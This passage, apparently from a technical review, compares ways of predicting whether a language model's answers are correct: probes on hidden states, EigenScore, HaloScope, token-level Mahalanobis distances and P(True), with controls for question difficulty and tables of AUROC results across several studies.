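Those gaps don't establish that hidden states contain more information than can be recovered from the model's output. Armstrong and colleagues measured the output by the average log-probability of each option's text, so the model never had all the options in one prompt. Their comparison doesn't show whether the direction would be more accurate than the model's own choice from a lettered list.

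The direction also did not help when a model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each trivia question and chose the one that scored highest along the direction. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have given 46.7%. They attributed the failure to the difference in format between the short options used to build the direction and the model's longer answers.

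### Distances without labels

Several methods avoid labels by measuring whether hidden states look scattered or unusual. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample ten answers to a question and measure how widely their hidden states spread. They take the state of each answer's last token at the middle layer, compute a ten-by-ten covariance matrix, and average the logarithms of its eigenvalues, which measure the spread along independent directions:

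EigenScore = (1 ÷ K) × Σ ln λᵢ, where K is the number of answers and λᵢ are the eigenvalues

A low score means the answers are similar. If two answers are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is 0. If their covariance is 0.9 instead, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 and the score falls to −0.83. The method adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue so that identical answers don't produce the logarithm of zero.

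EigenScore is a continuous measure similar to semantic entropy. It doesn't need a second model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but it also handles errors poorly when the model repeats them every time. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping the highest and lowest 0.2% of values in the model's next-to-last layer, because they suspected that these extreme values made answers too uniform.

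On open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, EigenScore did better on three of four datasets than both perplexity and word overlap between the sampled answers. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, need only one answer per question, plus a collection of unmarked answers from the same model. They subtract the average hidden state from each answer's state and find the directions along which the answers vary most. An answer that lies far out along those directions gets a high score:

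score = (1 ÷ k) × Σ σⱼ(f · vⱼ)²

Here f is the centred hidden state, vⱼ is one of the k directions, and σⱼ is a weight that is larger for directions with more variation. The method treats high-scoring answers as false and the rest as true, then trains a small neural network on these guessed labels.

This works only if false answers are outliers along the main directions of variation, which Du and colleagues expect when false answers are a small or moderate minority. The table gives AUROCs from their tests on the models' own answers.

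| Proxy | Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | OPT-6.7B, TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.591 | 0.695 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.520 | 0.701 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.418 | 0.701 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.732 | 0.724 |

HaloScope's result for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA is close to the 0.810 that Du and colleagues report for a classifier trained on true labels. Its lead on TriviaQA is much smaller. HaloScope also needs some labels, because it uses 100 marked answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cutoff between guessed true and guessed false. Cho and colleagues' centroid rule worked fairly well with 100 labels, though they tested it on supplied answers. They didn't compare it with HaloScope, so it's unclear which method makes better use of so few labels.

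On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues tested five simpler label-free measures, including the length of the hidden state and its distance from the nearest cluster. These measures had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62 on three models, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 for the best methods that used labels.

One of the five was local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the data occupy around a point. It uses the distances T₁ to Tₖ from that point to its k nearest neighbours:

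dimension = 1 ÷ average of ln(Tₖ ÷ Tⱼ), for j from 1 to k − 1

For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 0.96, about as expected for points along a line. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 4.7, because neighbours in a high-dimensional space tend to be about equally far away. Yin and colleagues used this measure to predict truthfulness, but in Cho and colleagues' reimplementation it reached only 0.51 to 0.58 on nine models, even though they chose the direction of the score that favoured it.

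They also tested the hidden score from LLM-Check, a detector by Sriramanan and colleagues. It resembles EigenScore but measures the spread among the tokens of a single answer, so it doesn't require repeated sampling. On GPT-2-Large, its best AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.79 for centroid distance. This test is narrow because it used an old, small model and supplied answers, while the method is intended for freely generated text.

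### A distance for every token

Many distance methods reduce an answer to one vector, either the last token's state or an average over all tokens. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, found that averaging first destroys most of the signal. On 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, Mahalanobis distances between averaged states were usually no better than chance at picking out bad answers. Their alternative measures each token separately:

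1. Collect good answers to the training questions and save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. For each layer, compute one centroid and one covariance matrix from those states.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's squared Mahalanobis distance from the centroid, then average over the tokens. A 32-layer model gives 32 numbers.
4. Compress these to ten numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality.

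The method has no centroid for wrong answers, so the basic distance measures only how much a new answer differs from good ones. A token may be unusual only because the topic is unusual, so a second version subtracts the token's distance to a background collection of text. If a token's distance is 50 to the good answers and 45 to the background, its relative distance is 5.

Computing the centroid from only good answers raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. This ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a user rejects the most doubtful ones. A ratio of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is the best possible. The table gives the ratios for Llama-3.1-8B.

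| Proxy | TruthfulQA | Science questions | TriviaQA | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, not averaged | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| EigenScore | 0.023 | 0.373 | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.196 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Factoscope | 0.017 | 0.316 | −0.046 | 0.048 | 0.727 |
| Relative token distances | 0.251 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
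| Relative token distances and sequence probability | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

Factoscope, a detector by He and colleagues, is a neural network that tracks how the model's hidden states and token predictions change from layer to layer. It must be trained on labelled answers. In this comparison, these changes helped on MMLU's exam questions but not on trivia.

Token distances alone beat sequence probability on only two of these five datasets, mathematics and MMLU. They were far worse than sequence probability on TriviaQA, where adding them to it raised the ratio only from 0.687 to 0.702. They seem to work best as a supplement to the model's probabilities. The same was true for single claims in a Mistral model's long answers, where distances alone had an AUROC of 0.647, the best probability-based score had 0.716, and a combination of the two reached 0.750.

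Versions of the method that include sequence probability added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, whereas methods based on repeated sampling added 315% to 700%. On most datasets, a few hundred training examples worked nearly as well as several thousand.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) again uses two reference groups, tokens from right answers and tokens from wrong answers. It measures each token's Mahalanobis distance from both groups, but uses derived features instead of the raw hidden states. It then trains a calibrator on the two distances and the model's original confidence.

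Both methods therefore end with a trained model that takes distances as inputs and, like a probe, can fail on unfamiliar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combination of token distances and sequence probability on other datasets, its ratio on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of sequence probability alone. On MMLU, its ratio fell only from 0.816 to 0.681, still well above that of sequence probability.

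## Which proxy does best when all are tested on the same questions?

A probe trained on hidden states usually does best when its training examples resemble the test questions. Its lead ranges from nothing to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, how strong the competing scores are, and whether those scores were also trained on labelled answers. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it can do worse than much simpler scores.

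### An early comparison of five methods

Mahaut and colleagues compared a trained probe, sequence probability, stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether a claim is true (their version of P(True)), and agreement among ten sampled answers. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four open-weight models: Falcon 7B and 40B, Mistral 7B, and Mixtral (47 billion parameters). These models are now about three years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

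One task was to separate true statements from false ones in a test set of 13,600 like the Victor Hugo example earlier, half of them true. The probe was a small neural network that read the 24th layer and was trained on 54,000 other statements. Its PR-AUC was between 0.87 and 0.96 on seven of the models. Sequence probability scored about 0.3 lower on average, only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stated confidence came close to the probe for one model, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. With that exception, every untrained score was at least 0.1 below the probe's.

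The other task was to predict, from the question alone, whether the model's greedy answer would be right. It used PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works of varying fame, with 11,000 questions for training and 2,800 for testing. The probe did best for every model. The other four methods scored close to chance or below it, except on the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B.

Mahaut and colleagues conclude that P(I know) is harder to estimate than the truth of a statement, because the best probe's PR-AUC was about 0.1 lower for P(I know). But the two scores can't be compared directly. The models answered so few PopQA questions correctly that the chance level also fell, from 0.5 to between 0.11 and 0.27.

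Was the comparison fair? The probe had tens of thousands of labelled examples and the other methods had none, which Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge as a clear advantage. The competing scores were also weaker than they needed to be:

- On PopQA, sequence probability covered the question's tokens. A model may find "What is George Rankin's occupation?" a perfectly predictable sentence without knowing who Rankin is. The result therefore tells us nothing about the probability of the answer "politician", which is what most other studies measure.
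- On statements, sequence probability had to rank sentences about different subjects against each other. A false sentence about a famous person can easily be more probable than a true one about an obscure person. Comparing the true and false versions of the same sentence would have removed this problem.
- The "Yes" score was the log-probability of that one word, in a prompt that also offered "No" and "Maybe". Kadavath and colleagues' formula divides by the total for both options, so it doesn't penalize a model for putting probability on unrelated words.

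In the experiment, the probe beat the simple scores, but it was trained on many labels and they used none, so the result doesn't establish that hidden states contain more information about truth than the output does.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues removed several of these problems by using every score to rank the same candidate answers to the same question, so recognising easy questions can't improve a score's results. They asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer because these are hard to guess and have one clear answer.

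One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates from Gemma-2-9B included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Sequence probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, since it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Averaging over tokens ranked two correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight.

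On average over the three main models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score did. This gap is relative, so if P(True) ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. It was 12.5% in a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, which used 200 sampled answers per question instead of 1,000.

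P(True) was the best output-based score in every case. For Llama, the probe's lead over P(True) was small because P(True) did well, but its lead over sequence probability was considerably larger. The researchers also tried stated confidence in early experiments but dropped it because it did poorly.

The probe again had labels that the other scores lacked, this time from 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. To prevent it from learning facts that would help on the test, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, books and companies in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained a classifier on only the words of the questions and answers. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it was 50.5% accurate, no better than guessing, while a probe on hidden states was 64.0% accurate. The probe must therefore have used something the model had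 computed. We can't tell from this control how well P(True) and the token probabilities would have done if a classifier had learned to combine them from the same labels.

### What 1,000 samples revealed

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer to the candidates, which led to the earlier 9% figure for hidden knowledge. By a stricter count, 7.2% of the questions had no right answer among the samples, a probability below 1% for the reference answer, and a perfect ranking by the probe.

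The probe's practical benefit was much smaller than the gap in knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when a program picks one answer from the 1,000 samples.

| Way of choosing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no sampling | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest sequence probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
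| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Any right answer in the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing by probe beat choosing by sequence probability by 1.4 percentage points on average. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in knowledge, the advantage was only half a point.

The two measures can disagree because the knowledge score counts every phrasing of the right answer, while choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first. Suppose there are two right and three wrong candidates. Ranking them right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right puts a right answer first but orders only three of the six right-wrong pairs correctly, while ranking them wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong orders four pairs correctly but puts a wrong answer first.

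The row with the reference answer added doesn't represent a usable method, because the researchers supplied the right answer. But it indicates that many of the correct answers the probe could recognise never appeared among the samples.

### Nineteen features under the same conditions

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared proxies more evenly in *From Signals to Transfer*. They extracted 19 features from each answer, including hidden states, token probabilities and attention patterns, and trained the same kind of linear probe on each feature with the same labels. They tested five open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets: three of short factual questions, two of yes-no questions and two of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80% of which were used for training.

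Each attention step consists of several heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. For each head, the lookback ratio compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Recent attention measures how much goes to the previous two tokens. Internal variance combines token entropy with two measures of how much the hidden states change from layer to layer. Token distances adapt Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, using one average Mahalanobis distance from good answers for each layer.

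The table gives averages over all the models and datasets for the most informative comparisons.

| Feature | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Recent attention and average token probability | 0.820 | 0.215 |
| Hidden state, last token at last layer | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Recent attention | 0.812 | 0.216 |
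| Hidden states from every layer | 0.809 | 0.268 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.154 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.185 |
| Token distances and average token probability | 0.660 | 0.595 |
| Token distances | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.326 |
| Average token probability | 0.572 | 0.282 |

The top six features are within 0.02 of each other, so none is clearly best. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found a similar tie between hidden states (AUROC 0.868) and a probe on the entropy of attention patterns (0.867), though the lookback ratio reached only 0.818. Using hidden states from every layer gave the probe many more inputs but didn't help.

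Hidden states beat the average token probability by 0.26 AUROC, close to the gap that Mahaut and colleagues found on a different metric. But most of this gap disappears when a linear probe is given more than one number from the output. With a single number, the probe can only rescale it and decide whether high values mean right or wrong, so labels add almost nothing. When Srey and colleagues gave the probe the ten highest probabilities at each step, averaged over the answer, AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.753, which reduced the gap to 0.07.

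This comparison may also understate how well the single-number scores work. Orgad and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 from the best token-probability scores on trivia. Srey and colleagues told the models to begin with the word "Answer:" in the multiple-choice and yes-no datasets, and such easily predicted tokens distort the average, as described earlier.

### Distances and combined features

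Token distances did far worse than the hidden states they are computed from. Their ECE of 0.624 is what one would expect if the probe rated nearly every new answer as wrong. This may have happened because the same correct answers were used to compute the centroids and to train the probe. Those answers would be artificially close to the centroid, so new answers would all look far away.

This result doesn't count against distance methods in general, because none of the 19 features compares an answer with separate centroids for right and wrong answers. That method came within 0.02 of a linear probe in Cho and colleagues' tests.

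Srey and colleagues conclude that adding probabilities to internal features reliably improves them. Their table shows small improvements for token distances (0.012) and recent attention (0.009), but a large one for internal variance. Its two measures of change between layers had AUROCs of 0.515 and 0.529 on their own, and token entropy had 0.583, but the three together reached 0.756. They didn't test the most obvious combination, raw hidden states plus token probabilities, so it's unclear whether probabilities would improve the best features.

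Internal variance was also the best calibrated feature, probably because its probe has only three weights and so has little room to overfit. A probe on a full hidden state has thousands of weights to fit with only about 800 training answers.

### How many labels a probe needs

On Qwen-3-8B, the strongest features reached useful accuracy with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels helped only modestly. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that 1,000 training questions worked nearly as well as 2,000. The 54,000 statements in Mahaut and colleagues' experiment were probably far more than the probe needed. One person can mark a few hundred answers by hand.

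More flexible probes improved results for some of the weak features but did little for hidden states and attention. On unfamiliar data, the flexible probes generally did worse than linear ones.

Probes need accurate training labels, however. On the three sets of factual questions, probes trained on a language-model judge's labels did better than those trained on labels from ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure. In a check of 300 answers, the judge's agreement with a human grader (kappa) was 0.82 to 0.96, while ROUGE-L's was as low as 0.23 on science questions.

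Asking for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made multiple-choice probes worse, even though the models' answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. But on competition mathematics, reasoning made Gemma's answers much better and also improved the probes. Srey and colleagues recommend asking for the answer alone by default.

### When the test questions differ from the training questions

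All results so far come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Srey and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, either of the same type (such as trivia and science questions) or a different type (such as trivia and yes-no questions). These are the AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B.

| Feature | New dataset, same type | New dataset, different type |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
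| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token at last layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Average token probability | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Token distances | 0.561 | 0.458 |

Hidden states and attention still do best when the new questions have the same format. When the format changes, the lookback ratio, which had ranked first, falls almost to chance. Internal variance then does best, scoring about 0.11 higher than the averaged hidden state.

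This ranking needs care. The covariance determinant, one of the two layer measures in internal variance, seems to do better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, where it averaged 0.529 across all the models. Srey and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The probe has to learn whether a high value means a right or a wrong answer, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite rules. A probe whose rule happened to fit the test set would then appear to transfer well.

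The ranking also changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B, but hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage. The evidence that raw internal features are fragile is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

### Claims in long answers

In the hardest test, three models wrote long answers of up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, places, works and events. A language model split the texts into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4 Mini graded each one. Some probes were trained on about 7,000 short answers from the seven datasets, and others on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over eight other sets of texts.

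| Score | Training data | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore, five samples | None | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |
| Hidden state, last token at last layer | Short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Hidden state, last token at last layer | Biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
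| Internal variance | Short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |

Token entropy did better than the hidden-state probes on all three models and roughly matched internal variance. It needs only one run and no labels. None of the scores did well, and on some subjects they were close to chance.

The outcome again changed when the hidden-state probe was tested on other claims from the same set of biographies as its training data. The probe scored 0.782 for Qwen, against 0.669 for token entropy, and it also led for Gemma. For Llama, it still scored lower, at 0.661 against 0.756.

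The comparison between the biographies and the other subjects is imperfect because the grader had reference texts for the first set of biographies but relied on its own knowledge for the rest. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from less reliable grading.

Srey and colleagues also ran one model's claims through another model. For claims written by Qwen-3-8B, internal variance in the smaller Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.687, slightly above the 0.681 from Qwen-3-8B's own internals. For Gemma's claims, Qwen3-4B reached 0.629, compared with 0.591 for Gemma itself. Researchers could use this method with closed models, whose hidden states are unavailable. But if a second model's internals predict errors equally well, the score doesn't necessarily reflect the first model's judgement of itself.

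### Why the margins differ so much

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared how well a probe and the entropy of the first answer token predicted whether at least one of six answers to a question would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher for a Llama model and 0.11 higher for a Gemma model. For a Qwen model the two were nearly tied, at 0.877 and 0.879.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-4.1, a closed model, so none of the methods used hidden states. P(True) beat an agreement score on three of four datasets, but on SimpleQA it scored 0.632 to the agreement score's 0.766. Classifiers trained on labelled answers beat the better of the two by 0.01 to 0.06 on every dataset, so labels help even without hidden states.

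The table lists the comparisons from oldest to newest, including some from earlier sections.

| Study | Models | Task | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahaut and colleagues | Eight, 7–47 billion parameters | True and false statements | Probe | About 0.3 PR-AUC over sequence probability |
| Mahaut and colleagues | Same eight | Predicting success from the question | Probe | Other methods mostly near chance |
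| Orgad and colleagues | Two instruction-tuned, 7–8 billion | Trivia, same answer tokens for both | Probe | 0.04–0.10 AUROC over logits |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Three, 7–9 billion | Ranking answers to one question | Probe | 14–57% (relative) over P(True) |
| Cho and colleagues | Nine | Supplied right and wrong answers | Probe and centroid distance tied | Within 0.02 AUROC |
| Srey and colleagues | Five, 4–12 billion | Seven datasets, familiar questions | Hidden states and attention tied | 0.07 AUROC over ten probabilities, 0.26 over one |
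| Srey and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | Different type of question | Internal variance | 0.11 AUROC over hidden states |
| Srey and colleagues | Three, 8–12 billion | Claims in long answers on new subjects | No consistent winner | Token entropy 0.02–0.11 AUROC over hidden states |
| *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* | GPT-4.1 | Four question sets | Trained classifiers without hidden states | 0.01–0.06 AUROC over P(True) or agreement |
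| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models | Facts and mathematics | Agreement | 0.006 Brier score over a probe trained to predict disagreement |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Whether any of six answers is right | Probe, or a tie | 0–0.15 AUROC over first-token entropy |

The results vary partly because they are in different units. Gekhman and colleagues report relative percentages, so a 57% gap can't be compared with a 0.26 difference in AUROC. The choice of baseline matters more. With the same models, questions and labels, Srey and colleagues' margin falls from 0.26 to 0.07 when the baseline uses ten probabilities instead of one. The model also makes a large difference. Gekhman and colleagues' gap was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama on the same kinds of question.

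The studies also differ in whether a proxy can score well by detecting which questions are hard. It can in most rows of the table, but not in Gekhman and colleagues' test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested both cases on a model that was still partway through its reasoning. Hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. A probe's advantage over token probabilities on a mixed set of questions may therefore come largely from detecting hard questions, which a classifier might also learn to do from the question's text.

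## How much do hidden states add to what the question and answer already show?

Hidden states usually add something, but how much depends on the baseline. For one small model, a probe beat classifiers that used only the question's text by more than 20 percentage points, while for another it barely beat them on one dataset. Adding hidden states to a baseline that already combined the question, the answer, token probabilities and repeated samples raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.060. Much of what a probe detects is question difficulty, which other models' hidden states predict about as well.

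### How a difficulty detector gets a high score

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A score of 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one uses no information about the model's internal state. But 75% of the right answers are to easy questions, compared with 12.5% of the wrong ones. Counting ties as half,

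AUROC = 0.75 × 0.875 + ½ × (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) = 0.81

That is about how well the question-only probes described earlier did on trivia. The source of the 0.81 matters if someone presents the score as the model's assessment of itself, but it may not matter to a user who only wants to know which answers to double-check.

Researchers use four controls to test this explanation:

- They train a classifier on the question's text alone. If it matches the probe, predicting the errors didn't require hidden states.
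- They train a probe on another model's hidden states to predict the first model's errors. Both models process the same question, so only information specific to the first model should give its own states an advantage.
- They compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty is then constant, and the score in the example above falls to 0.5.
- They add the probe to a baseline built from output-side information, meaning everything available without hidden states, and measure the improvement.

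### Classifiers that see only the question

Earlier sections described a text classifier that beat probes on trivia and a bag-of-words classifier that matched most early-layer probes on factual recall. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared every probe with four text classifiers. One used the question's words, and another used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third added the question's subject, and the fourth also added its difficulty category. A probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best text classifier.

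Kazei wrote a dataset of 784 questions for this purpose, covering well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure facts, a classifier could have predicted most errors by looking for a recent year in the question. On this dataset, the margin for Qwen3-1.7B was 3.0 percentage points for all facts from before the cutoff and −2.5 points for the obscure ones, neither clearly different from zero.

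The results on two standard datasets varied much more between models. The table gives the margins in percentage points, measured on samples with equal numbers of correct and other responses.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, refusals left out | 20.8 | 17.7 |

Size doesn't explain Llama's lead, since Qwen3-4B is larger, and refusals don't explain most of it. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 2%, and a refusal counted as a failure, but about five sixths of Llama's margin remained when Kazei left the refusals out. Kazei suspects the cause is the post-training of the Llama 3 models, which included a stage that taught them to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That is plausible, but comparing two model families can't show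 which of their differences is responsible.

The same probes were often better at predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. For this task, the margin on Kazei's dataset was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama. Kazei points out that refusing is the model's own action, so the hidden state just before the first word has to contain the decision in some form. But a model can produce an answer without representing whether it is true.

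These text classifiers were simple, and stronger ones might reduce Llama's margin. They also had no access to the answer or its token probabilities, so the 20-point margins show only that Llama's hidden states contain more information than these classifiers could extract from the question.

### Another model's hidden states

A peer model's hidden states capture much more about a question than a bag of words does. *Masked by Consensus* trained logistic regressions on the hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. The hidden states came from the target itself, two other models of similar size, and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't write answers. Three datasets tested factual recall and two tested mathematics.

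The table gives the AUROC of the target's own states minus that of the best alternative, averaged over layers. Each range covers the datasets of that type.

| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
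| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full sets of factual questions, Gemma was the only model whose own states had an advantage. Gemma's states were also usually the best alternative for predicting the other models' errors, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

However, testing on all the questions could hide information specific to one model. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Llama's hidden states predict Llama's success, they will usually predict Qwen's too, even if they contain nothing about Qwen. The researchers kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the target model's own states predicted its accuracy significantly better than the other model's states in all nine factual comparisons,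 but had no consistent advantage in mathematics.

*Masked by Consensus* reports a factual advantage of about 5%, meaning that the target's own states closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC, a gain of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The published figures also imply that the target's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on all factual questions. Most of the probes' success therefore seems to come from difficulty that the models share.

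These averages include the early layers, where the advantage was close to zero. The advantage became reliably positive 25% to 40% of the way through the network, which would make sense if it reflected whether the model had retrieved the fact. *Masked by Consensus* also reports the advantage at the best layer, which was 0.030 to 0.081 on factual disagreements for the three models. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, had a small layer-averaged advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third.

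The disagreement test puts the peer at a disadvantage. A question is included only if the peer's result is the opposite of the target's, so any information about the peer's own success is misleading about the target's. The consistent advantage of a model's own hidden states is good evidence that they contain something specific to that model, but its size doesn't measure how much they would help on ordinary questions, and they barely helped on the full sets.

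Another experiment suggests that much of the shared signal is familiarity with the people and things a question mentions, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results also suggested. The researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, then trained probes on the target's hidden states for that sentence. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. On grade-school mathematics, the probe trained on these reduced questions performed at chance.

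### Five other models as a measure of difficulty

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured shared difficulty more directly. They asked six open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to name 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words from their definitions. For four of the models, they compared several ways of predicting which words each model would fail to name. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

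| Predictor | English and Chinese |
|---|---|
| Average failure of the other five models | 0.86–0.93 |
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 |
| Entropy of 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Four features of the word, such as its frequency and length | 0.60–0.75 |
| Probe on hidden states, before any answer | 0.58–0.72 |

The five other models predicted failure far better than any probe. The four word features also beat every Chinese probe, scoring 0.73 to 0.75 against 0.65 to 0.67, but three of the four English probes beat them.

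Neither the average failure of the five other models nor the word features would work as a detector in practice, because a researcher must already know the right word to judge whether those models failed on a definition or to measure the word's frequency and length. These predictors show how much of a model's failure can be predicted without access to the model. Xia and colleagues conclude that the probe may be useful as a warning signal that takes little compute, but isn't evidence of self-knowledge beyond shared difficulty. The comparison can't rule out such knowledge either, because a weak predictor can still contain information that a strong one lacks. Testing for it would require checking whether adding the probe to the average of the other models improves the predictions.

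### Right and wrong answers to one question

Probes can do better than chance when question difficulty is constant. In Xi and colleagues' test described earlier, the AUROC for answers to the same question was about 0.65. But those answers still differ in wording, so the probe might be detecting something visible in the text.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The model had to decide whether a statement in a logic puzzle was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states for the puzzle and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and the test excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

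On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the baseline added six facts about each puzzle to token probabilities, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681, and hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be due to chance. The baseline also had an unusual advantage, since one of the six facts was which option was correct.

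The result was clearer for pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty. But a bag-of-words classifier given the same puzzle and 48 tokens reached 75%, so the text already contained the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

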